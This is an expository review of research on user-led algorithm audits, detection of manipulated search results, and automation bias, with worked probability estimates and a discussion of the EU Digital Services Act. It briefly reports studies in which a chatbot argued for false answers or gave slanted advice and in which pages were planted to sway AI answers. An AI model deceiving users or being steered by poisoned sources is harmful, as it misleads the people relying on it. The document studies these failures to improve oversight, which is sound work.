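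| Jones and colleagues | Chatbot argued for false answers | Only that the advisor might be wrong | Not measured as a rate | None | Yes, through the advisor's record and feedback on it |
| Choi and colleagues | Corrupted sources and slanted advice | Yes, before they gave their verdict | 60% | 30% | No |

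## How much can an audit by users establish?

Users who audit a system can establish that a fault exists, and they have repeatedly found faults that specialists overlooked. Finding nothing is harder to interpret. A group can notice things that most of its members miss, but extra members add little if they all miss the same things. Finding nothing is therefore good evidence against manipulation only if such a group would usually have caught it.

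### From public complaints to organised workshops

An algorithm audit usually means querying an algorithm many times and using its output to infer how it behaves and what effects it may have, a definition that *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) takes from earlier research. Specialists have done most of these audits, but they can test only for problems they think of, and people who use a system every day may run into others.

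The least organised user audits begin when someone posts an odd result online and other people look into it. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) describes how Twitter users came to suspect that the site's image-cropping algorithm favoured white faces over Black ones. They tried it on more pictures, posted evidence for and against, and built on one another's findings. Researchers call this everyday algorithm auditing.

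An audit by users can involve far more people than a workshop, but nobody decides what they should test. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) examined four such audits, and none had set criteria or made specific recommendations. The audits consisted mostly of tweets expressing emotion, not tests or measurements. The paper suggests judging them partly by other standards, such as whether they built a community. As evidence about a ranker, though, they are useful mainly when people complain. If nobody complains about a manipulated result, there is no record of how many people saw or examined it.

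DeVos and colleagues organised a more structured search with 23 people. Participants first ran Google Images searches that the researchers already considered biased, such as "librarian", which returned mostly white women. They then tried their own ideas. They typically identified the expected biases and often found others. Many pointed out, for instance, that the wedding pictures left out disabled people. Over the next two weeks, 22 of them submitted 160 diary reports of possible harms, 74 from ordinary use and 86 from deliberate searching.

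The reports varied in quality, and only 77 described a problem as both harmful and connected with an algorithm. DeVos and colleagues encouraged people to send in cases they were unsure about, and paid $5 per report, up to $30. The total shows how many concerns a small group can raise, but we can't tell from it how many were right.

Other researchers have built tools to help users collect evidence. One of them, WeAudit, guides people through investigating and then discussing the output of image generators. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), WeAudit's users found subtle failures during a several-week field study, and practitioners considered their reports good enough to act on.

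Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022), in *End-User Audits*, created IndieLabel, a tool for auditing Perspective API, a widely used system that rates how toxic a comment is. An auditor rates about 20 comments, and the tool predicts how that person would rate a much larger set (Stanford HAI, *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits*, 2022). It then shows where Perspective's ratings differ from these predictions. An audit takes about half an hour.

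Specialists had already audited Perspective, so Lam and colleagues could compare users' findings with those of specialists. The 17 non-technical participants found problems that the specialists had found, along with others that few people had reported. For example, Perspective was too lenient with veiled forms of hate and too strict with slurs that the targeted communities had reclaimed. This comparison is a rare check of users' findings against an outside standard, though it covers only faults that somebody already knew about.

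Participants also disagreed with one another. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others objected to any use of it. Adding more auditors would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what the system should do.

In other audits, users set the standards themselves. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston, 2026) describes this approach with two health-related systems. One predicts which patients in Scotland are likely to need hospital treatment within a year, and the other analyses children's speech to help psychologists understand their bonds with caregivers. Participants identified effects missing from existing lists of AI harms, but needed help working out how to measure them.

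The University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) describes a study with 17 participants, including patient representatives, teachers and parents. They felt constrained by having to pass or fail each aspect of a system and asked for a third option. That option would also help in an audit for manipulation, where someone may find a snippet slightly odd without being ready to call it tampering. The project behind the study, Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies, has since released a free auditing tool (University of Glasgow, *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy*, 2026).

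### Why tampering is harder to find than bias

Most of these successes involve patterns, such as a group that keeps being left out. DeVos and colleagues note that image search makes such patterns easy to see because it shows many results side by side, but that some harms consist of a single bad item. A manipulated page is usually a single item. In the Glasgow workshops, which included both kinds of fault, participants who quickly noticed that the famous doctors were mostly European men accepted a comedian among the painkillers.

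What people notice also depends on their own lives. In the study by DeVos and colleagues, a participant who hoped to marry a woman searched for "lesbian wedding" because she was tired of seeing straight weddings. *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) found that people from marginalised gender or sexual orientation groups were more likely to rate examples of bias as severely harmful. It found no similar pattern for race.

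DeVos and colleagues suggest giving people auditing roles that suit their experience. For spotting manipulation, useful experience might include writing web pages to rank well or moderating a forum. The Reddit moderators who reported posts meant to influence AI answers presumably knew what ordinary posts in their communities looked like. A group varied in age, sex and ethnicity may still include nobody with that kind of knowledge.

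People who look for a particular fault can also see it where it does not exist. Some participants in DeVos and colleagues' study searched for a term because they expected a bias, then decided on little or no evidence that they had been right. One or two pictures of a certain type of person sometimes convinced participants that the results were biased and sometimes that they were diverse. People who expect manipulation could similarly mistake an odd but unmanipulated snippet for evidence of it.

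AI tools may help auditors search more widely, but they also introduce a risk that auditors will rely on them too much. Park and colleagues had 71 people try to make a shopping chatbot fail, both with and without AI assistance. One AI agent suggested things to try, another flagged possible failures, and a third drafted the report. With this help, the average success rate of people's attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person tried a broader range of attacks.

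But people often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change, and its suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next. If every auditor uses the same assistant, they may all miss the faults it misses, even if each finds more than before.

### When 21 people are no better than one

If each of $n$ people independently has a probability $p$ of noticing a manipulation, the chance that at least one of them notices is

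$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 21 people each independently have a 10% chance of noticing a manipulated result, the chance that at least one of them notices is $1-0.9^{21}$, or 89%. The group would then detect manipulation quite well, even though each person misses nearly all of it.

But the 10% could also be an average over very different manipulations. Suppose four in five are invisible to everyone, and half of people notice each of the rest. The average person still notices 10%, but the group notices only about 20%, because it almost always catches the visible ones and never the others.

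Shared trust can have a similar, weaker effect. Suppose that in half of all sessions an impressive start leaves each user with only a 2% chance of noticing manipulation, and that in the other half users are warier and each has an 18% chance. The average is again 10%.

| How the 10% average arises | Chance that at least one of 21 people notices | With 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a 10% chance with every manipulation | 89% | Almost 100% |
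| Trusting sessions (2%) and wary sessions (18%) are equally common | 67% | 93% |
| Half of people notice one manipulation in five, and nobody notices the rest | 20% | 20% |

In the last case, recruiting another 79 people would not help unless they could examine something different, such as the sources behind the results.

Differences between people help the group catch manipulations, unlike differences between the manipulations themselves. If one of the 21 people always notices and the other 20 each have a 5.5% chance, the average is still 10%, but the group catches every manipulation as long as that one person speaks up. This is a good reason to recruit people with different kinds of experience.

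Discussion can reduce that advantage. If people follow the first speaker, and each workshop has a 10% chance of noticing a manipulation, the chance that at least one of three workshops notices it is only 27%.

### What a verdict is worth

Suppose 5% of the lists in an audit contain a manipulation, and one person judges a list with a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 30%, the figures from Choi and colleagues' experiment. If the person calls it manipulated, Bayes' rule gives the probability that they are right:

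$$P(M\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi H}{\pi H+(1-\pi)F}=\frac{0.05\times0.60}{0.05\times0.60+0.95\times0.30}\approx 0.095$$

$M$ means that the list is manipulated, $\pi$ is the probability of that before anyone looks, $H$ is the detection rate, and $F$ is the false alarm rate. If $\pi = 0.05$, $H = 0.6$ and $F = 0.3$, then 50 of 1,000 lists would be manipulated. The person would flag 30 of those and 285 of the 950 untouched lists, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct.

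If the person finds nothing wrong, the probability falls from 5% to 2.9%:

$$P(M\mid\text{no alarm})=\frac{0.05\times0.40}{0.05\times0.40+0.95\times0.70}\approx 0.029$$

One person's verdict is weak evidence either way. Several independent verdicts would be stronger evidence; if five people all called the list manipulated, the probability that it was would rise to about 63%.

False alarms also affect how an audit should combine opinions. With a 30% false alarm rate, at least one of 21 independent people would object to an untouched list more than 99.9% of the time, so a single objection would be almost no evidence of manipulation. Requiring a majority of at least 11 would work much better, flagging 83% of manipulated lists and only 2.6% of untouched ones. If 5% of lists are manipulated, as before, a majority verdict of manipulation would be right about 62% of the time.

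That calculation also assumes that the group's members judge independently. If a snippet is clumsy but honest, most of them may suspect it for the same reason. A majority rule would also discard the objection of the only person who recognises a trick. It makes more sense to investigate such an objection than to count it as one vote out of 21.

How much a clean audit proves depends on which kind of group ran it. Assuming for simplicity that nobody raises false alarms, a clean result from a group that catches 89% of manipulations lowers the probability of manipulation from 5% to 0.6%. If the group catches only 20%, the probability falls to 4.0%. For a manipulation that leaves no visible sign, such as a page pushed far down the list, it stays at 5%.

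The audit may also have tried the wrong queries. Suppose people use a search engine for 10,000 different queries and an attacker has targeted ten of them. An audit of 50 queries chosen at random has only about a 5% chance of including any of the ten, so even auditors who spot every manipulated result they see would report a clean result about 95% of the time.

### Planting manipulations to measure an audit

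The Glasgow team knew that participants had accepted a manipulated result only because the team had planted it. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge that they discovered these limits by observing what participants missed, and that the participants' own auditing did not reveal them. In an audit of a real search engine, the organisers would not know which results had been manipulated, so they would have seen 21 people approve a list without knowing whether those people were right.

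Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake threats, such as an image of a gun, into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners do not know which threats are fake, so they have to examine every bag the same way. Their employer can measure how many of the fake threats they catch.

An audit could mix three kinds of list: real ones that the organisers want to check, copies with planted manipulations, and lists that the organisers have good reason to believe are untouched. The detection rate is the share of manipulated copies that participants flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of untouched lists they flag. If participants don't know which kind they are looking at, both rates should give some idea of how well they examined the real lists.

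Suppose an auditor finds 12 of 20 different planted manipulations. The best estimate of their detection rate is 60%, but with so few cases a 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. We would learn much less about manipulations in general from having 20 people judge the same planted page, because its manipulation might be unusually easy or hard to spot.

The planted cases also need to resemble what real attackers do. If the organisers plant only repeated brand names, a high score doesn't show whether users would notice fluent promotional text or false sources that agree with one another. The organisers should therefore report a separate rate for each type of manipulation. Even then, an attacker may use a method they did not anticipate.

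Participants should record their verdicts individually before any discussion. For each list, they could write down whether any result seems wrong, which one, why, and how sure they are. These records can be used to count how many people noticed each manipulated result and to check whether everyone missed the same ones. A record of which results each person opened would help distinguish those who did not look from those who looked and misjudged.

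Airport software tells screeners immediately when they catch or miss a projected threat. An audit should withhold this feedback until the end. Otherwise, participants would learn what the planted cases look like, and later ones would seem easier to find than real manipulations.

The organisers also need a safe place to put false content. They could use a private copy of the search engine, or software that changes only what participants see, as the Cornell researchers did with Google. Planting false pages on the public web could mislead other people, even after the organisers deleted them.

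### An experiment on earlier experience

Planted manipulations could also help test whether a good start makes people less likely to notice tampering, which the Glasgow workshops could not establish. Participants would work alone and first spend the same amount of time on searches with good results, searches with poor results, or a task unrelated to searching. Equal time would keep tiredness from explaining any difference between the groups.

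The researchers could get both good and poor results from the same ranker by choosing easy or hard queries. Participants would need to know enough about the subjects to judge the results, since Jones and colleagues found that an advisor's record made little difference when people could not see it.

In the test, half of each group would see lists from a lexical ranker and the other half lists from a neural one, making six groups. Everyone would judge one manipulated list and one untouched list, in random order. The researchers would insert the same manipulated page at the same position for both rankers, so only the surrounding results would differ. They would also give both rankers the same neutral name, so that a label such as "AI-powered" wouldn't affect the answers.

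| Possible cause of missed manipulations | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Trust earned during the session | People notice least after good results and most after poor ones |
| Practice at looking for other faults | People notice less after either kind of search than after the unrelated task |
| A coherent list that makes the page seem to belong | People notice less with the neural ranker, whatever they did first |
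| General faith in search engines, or a manipulation that is simply hard to see | People notice about equally little in every group |

People who have just seen poor results might dismiss the manipulated page as another ordinary mistake. The questionnaire should therefore ask separately whether a result belongs in the list and whether someone has tampered with it. Afterwards, the researchers could point to the page and ask again to find out whether people could see the problem once they looked for it.

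This experiment would need many more people than a workshop. To compare two groups with detection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard estimate of the number needed in each is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. For rates of 30% and 50%, the formula gives 90 people per group, and a slightly more careful version gives 93. Six groups of 95 would take 570 people. If the researchers had split the 21 Glasgow participants into two groups, they would have had roughly a one in six chance of detecting a difference that large.

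Some comparisons need even more people. Most detection rates in earlier experiments were below 20%, and distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 15% takes about 140 people per group. Showing that a good start matters more with one ranker than with the other takes about twice as many people per group as a simple comparison, because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four groups instead of two.

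### Questions that need more than the results page

After each task, the Glasgow participants marked a diagram of the search system to show where they wanted more information or control. They could not have answered some of their questions, such as what standards the ranker used, even by reading carefully.

| Question | Evidence needed | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Does this result seem wrong or harmful to the people it concerns? | The results page | Users |
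| Is the claim true, and do the sources support it independently? | The sources, their authors and their dates | Users with enough time, or specialists |
| Does the system favour certain sites? | Results for many queries, preferably from several systems | Researchers |
| What have people actually seen over several months? | Logs, or records that users donate | The operator, or researchers working with users |
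| Why did a page fall or disappear, and who changed the rules? | Ranking scores and records of changes | The operator, or an auditor with access |

User surveys can give a rough picture of problems to investigate further, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research organisation. Software that collects pages automatically can measure how often something appears or compare results for different search terms. The two methods work well together because users can suggest what to look for and researchers can measure how common it is.

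Donated records can show what people encounter outside a workshop. *MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a system that collects a community's real conversations with language models, along with what each person was trying to do and how they thought it went. These self-assessments can miss manipulation, since someone who was deceived may report that everything went well. But researchers could return to the record if they later learned that a source was false.

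A complaint alone does not give people enough information to fix the system. Park and colleagues interviewed four practitioners, who wanted to know what an audit had covered and how to reproduce each failure so they could check whether a repair had worked. For a search result, the audit would need to record at least the exact query, the time, the full list of results and copies of the pages as they appeared then, because both the ranking and the pages may change by the next day.

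### What the Digital Services Act gives users and auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives auditors and some researchers, but not ordinary users, access to internal records. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated Google Search and Bing as the first such search engines in April 2023.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess the risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to elections and public health. The assessment must consider how deliberate manipulation of the service affects those risks. Article 37 requires each company to pay for an independent audit, at least once a year, of whether it meets its obligations. The company must give the auditors all relevant data, let them into its premises and answer their questions.

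The auditors cannot work for the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. Their opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, they must recommend improvements, and the company has one month to explain what it will do about them. The company must later publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential information.

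These auditors could look up who changed a ranking rule, which users could not do. But their job is to check compliance with the law, and a company can comply even if somebody has manipulated its results for a particular query. The Act does not require the auditors to recruit users or plant test cases.

The company also chooses its auditor. Rezk and colleagues cite the concern that vague rules leave auditors a lot of discretion and so give companies a reason to pick lenient ones. *User-Based Algorithmic Auditing* (Hacohen, 2023) makes a legal case for audits by users as an independent check on what platforms report about themselves.

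The Act gives users a smaller role. They can complain to a national regulator if they think a company has broken the rules, and the preamble says companies should involve users' representatives in risk assessments where appropriate. Users have no right to inspect a ranker or order an audit. Article 40 allows researchers approved by a regulator to obtain internal data to study systemic risks. Users who suspect that someone has removed a page from the results would therefore need to persuade a researcher or a regulator to ask for the records.

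## What brings checking back?

In experiments, people catch more errors after they have seen a system fail, when the interface makes them think before showing the system's answer, and when they read a warning that a ranking is biased. These remedies take time or effort, and some make people reject correct answers. None of them helps users detect manipulation that leaves no visible sign on the page.

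### Seeing the system fail

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could check its diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They had already learned to diagnose the faults by hand, and the researchers had warned them to always cross-check the aid. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then saw a run of correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one at the end.

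Two of the 44 students who had seen an early failure followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The numbers are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Whether the aid had been right five times or 20 times before the final failure made no significant difference.

Trust and checking did not change together. Among the students who worked with the aid for two hours, an early failure sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed high as their trust returned. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to test a diagnosis, while students without an early failure opened 92.0%. The second group's trust rose for most of the session, but their checking did not significantly decline. This fits poorly with the idea that growing trust steadily reduces scrutiny. Perhaps the students settled into a checking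 routine early on.

Reichenbach and colleagues also worked out why 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of these remembered a nitrogen flow as normal when it was well below normal.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

Opening more readings could therefore have helped only six of the 11.

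People can also learn a narrow lesson from a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 23 engineering students on a similar simulation. During training, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults for one group, while the other group was only told that it might fail. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the group that had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of the group that had experienced failures.

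By the second missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had presumably learned from its mistake, because an unannounced fault soon pushed the spacecraft into a critical state. A searcher who misses a manipulated page usually gets no such sign of the mistake.

Experiencing missed faults did not help participants catch wrong diagnoses. At the end of the test, 74% of all participants followed a wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the reverse pattern. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

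For search, this suggests that showing people a page that someone has pushed up the ranking would not prepare them to look for one pushed down, so a course would need examples of both. It would also need to point out each failure people missed, whereas manipulations planted to measure an audit work best without feedback. The students in both simulations practiced for about four hours before they started using the aid, far longer than most searchers would accept.

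### Answering for the result

Accountability means that people expect to have to justify what they did. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students using an automated aid showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

The effect of accountability is less clear among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

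*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that accountability helped in a simulated combat task with 52 students. Students whose automated decision aid was 60% reliable made more identification errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

Reminding people that they are responsible works less well than making them answer to someone. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which stressing users' responsibility for the final decision did not help. Showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score helped, probably because it gave them something to examine.

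Most people searching at home don't have to justify their judgments to anyone. Audit organisers could ask each participant to justify their verdicts, but would need to ask about approvals as well as objections. If participants had to explain only the manipulations they missed, their safest course would be to object to everything.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think for themselves before using an AI's advice. In the first, people made a decision, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their minds. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The researchers compared these designs with two that immediately showed the suggestion and an explanation, and with no AI at all.

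The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that prompted thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
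| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, their users still did worse than people who had no AI. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, so their experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting half a minute.

Overall accuracy barely changed, even though people caught more of the AI's mistakes. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. People also rated these designs as more complex than the ones that showed the AI's suggestion immediately.

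Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the designs helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped others, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy such work improved more than others at finding the best replacement, but about as much as others at picking the right ingredient to remove.

Someone who searches because they don't know the answer can't easily decide on one before seeing the results, but they can write down what a good list should contain. The facilitators could have asked the Glasgow participants what kinds of pages they expected before showing them the Tylenol results. Few would have listed a comedian's biography, although some might have accepted it after reading that she had appeared in the commercials.

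### Warnings about rankings and answers

In Epstein and Robertson's original voting experiments, people who noticed a biased ranking moved towards the favoured candidate about as much as everyone else. Explicit alerts did reduce the shift in three further experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries, reported in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018). Without an alert, biased results increased the number of people who preferred the favoured candidate by 39.0%. An alert about the bias reduced the increase to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert to 13.8%.

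The alerts changed people's conclusions and also led them to click on lower-ranked results more and spend more time on them. An alert also identifies the ranking as biased, whereas people who notice the bias on their own have to decide whether one candidate comes first because the ranking is biased or because that candidate is better.

Even the detailed alert left about a third of the effect in place. It also depended on the researchers knowing that the ranking was biased, which they did because they had biased it themselves. A real search engine would need a reliable way to detect bias. If it showed a general warning on every page instead, people would have no reason to examine one page more closely than another, and many would probably learn to ignore the warning.

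A warning was less effective in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, where the warning and "Sponsored" labels removed only about a seventh of the chatbot's influence on which books people chose. They identified the books the chatbot would promote but did not give people a more balanced account of the alternatives.

### Source passages or an AI's explanation

Another approach is to make checking easier. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong but plausible, and participants marked each one as correct or incorrect.

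One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked as most relevant to the answer. A third saw an AI's explanation of whether the article supported the answer. The last two groups could not open the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
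| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Both aids saved time, and the differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. But people who saw explanations accepted far more answers and caught far fewer of the wrong ones. They were just as confident as the other groups.

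The last two rows follow from the published averages. Accepting a wrong answer raises acceptance and lowers accuracy, so with 30% of the answers wrong, the share of wrong answers that people caught is

$$H=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{acceptance}+0.3}{0.6}$$

For the explanation group, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3)/0.6, or about 40%.

The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, such as a location. On more complicated answers, such as lists and summaries, people with explanations were less accurate than people with the full article. People with passages may also have been less accurate, since three paragraphs can leave out something the answer depends on, but that difference was not statistically significant.

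#### Why an explanation can add trust

An explanation can make an answer more believable simply by being there. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely work through each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent.

An explanation can also look like a second opinion. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but the same language model wrote both the answers and the explanations, and it was instructed to justify each answer. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, but when it defended one, participants had two sources that appeared to agree and no article to compare them with. An explanation like this is good evidence only if it is hard for the model to write an equally convincing one for a wrong answer.

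Irons and colleagues also note that the passages only supplied evidence for readers to judge, while the explanation included a recommended verdict. Earlier research on automation found that people are less likely to catch errors when a system makes the decision as well as collecting the information.

Irons and colleagues found that participants trusted the explanations no more than other groups trusted the passages or the article, but the explanations raised trust in the AI that had supplied the answers. They suggest that people who accepted more answers may have inferred that the AI was accurate, which could then have made them less critical. Because participants completed the questionnaire at the end, it cannot show whether the trust or the acceptance came first.

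In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, easier explanations reduced overreliance. That seems to conflict with this result, but people in those experiments could compare the explanation with the maze in front of them. The explanations about endangered animals were quick to read, though people had no way to verify them.

### When doubt makes people less accurate

A remedy that only makes people more suspicious will help them catch errors and also make them reject good answers. The figures from Irons and colleagues suggest that the choice between passages and explanations mostly had this kind of effect. Sensitivity, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, comes out at about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for passages and 1.8 for explanations. The groups differed much more in how readily they objected. (Some of the explanation group's discernment was really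 the model's, since it sometimes told them that an answer was wrong.)

The value of extra doubt depends on how common errors are. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and people behave as they did in the experiment.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 13 | 87 | 100 |
| Three passages | 10 | 151 | 161 |
| AI explanation | 30 | 18 | 48 |

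People shown explanations would make the fewest mistakes overall but would miss the most wrong answers. Showing passages would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than six times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. That could easily be true of a drug dose, but probably not of a film's release date. In practice, people might object less often once they found that most answers were right, so the table is only a rough guide.

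BrainFacts describes a study in which AI raised 40 clinicians' accuracy at reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes, or a little under two in every 100 readings. Making the clinicians ignore the AI would have prevented those mistakes, but it would also have lost the gain of about nine correct readings in every 100.

To get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, users need information that differs between the two. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which users trusted an AI less and were more accurate when it expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". They also suggest having the AI argue for and against an answer, which has shown promise in other experiments but has not eliminated overreliance.

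### How long the effects last

In these experiments, the extra checking after an early failure lasted longest. It continued through two hours of work and 20 correct diagnoses. The session then ended, so nobody knows whether the students would have checked as carefully a week later. Bahner and colleagues trained and tested their participants on the same day.

Trust recovers sooner than checking declines, at least over these periods. In Kraus et al. (2019), people using an automated driving system trusted it less after a malfunction but regained trust as they kept using it. A survey at that point might suggest that the malfunction's effect had worn off, even if they were still watching the road more closely.

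The experiments on meals and endangered animals took about 15 minutes each and measured what people did while they used the special design. Over months, people might get better at deciding before they see the AI's answer, or they might start entering any guess to see it sooner. The tests of election alerts also covered a single search session, which is too short to show whether people would stop reading the alerts.

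### Matching the remedy to the failure

The remedies address the three ways of missing a manipulation to different degrees.

| Remedy | User did not look | User looked but misjudged | Nothing was visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience of failures | Encourages checking for the kind of failure they met | Helps if feedback shows what a failure looks like | No help |
| Accountability | Gives a reason to look | Little help without relevant knowledge | No help |
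| Deciding first | Prompts some thought, but does not open a source | Gives a judgment to compare with the answer | No help |
| Alert about a biased ranking | Directs attention further down the page | States that the ranking is biased | Helps only if someone else has found the bias |
| Passages from the source | Makes looking quicker | Helps if they contain the relevant fact | Can expose an unsupported claim, but not a false source |
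| AI explanation | May replace looking | Helps when the explanation is right | No help if the model relied on the same false source |

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines the roles of users, technical design and organisations in automation bias. When a manipulation leaves no visible trace on the page, more careful checking by users does little, and the remedy has to come from the system's design or from an organisation that monitors the system.

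One option is to show an answer's provenance, meaning who published each source, when it appeared, and which other sources it depends on. This could reveal that three apparently independent articles all rely on one page. It would help less against a short promotional comment on a genuine Reddit page, because the page's origin would look normal.

Comparing rankings from different systems can expose changes that affect only one of them, as Liu and colleagues' comparison of AI search tools did. This method would miss a false page that fools every system. A difference between rankings is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove tampering.

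Automated monitoring can examine far more pages than people can, but it has the same problem with false alarms. If one product description in 100 were manipulated, about half of the perplexity filter's alarms would be false at the rates reported in *SCI-Defense*, and the filter would miss more than three-quarters of the manipulations.

Changing the ranking can sometimes remove its influence without anyone having to notice that influence. Epstein and colleagues eliminated the effect on voting preferences only when they alternated results favouring each candidate. This method suits an election with two candidates and pages that clearly favour one or the other. In a search about a medicine, it could give a false claim as much prominence as the evidence against it.
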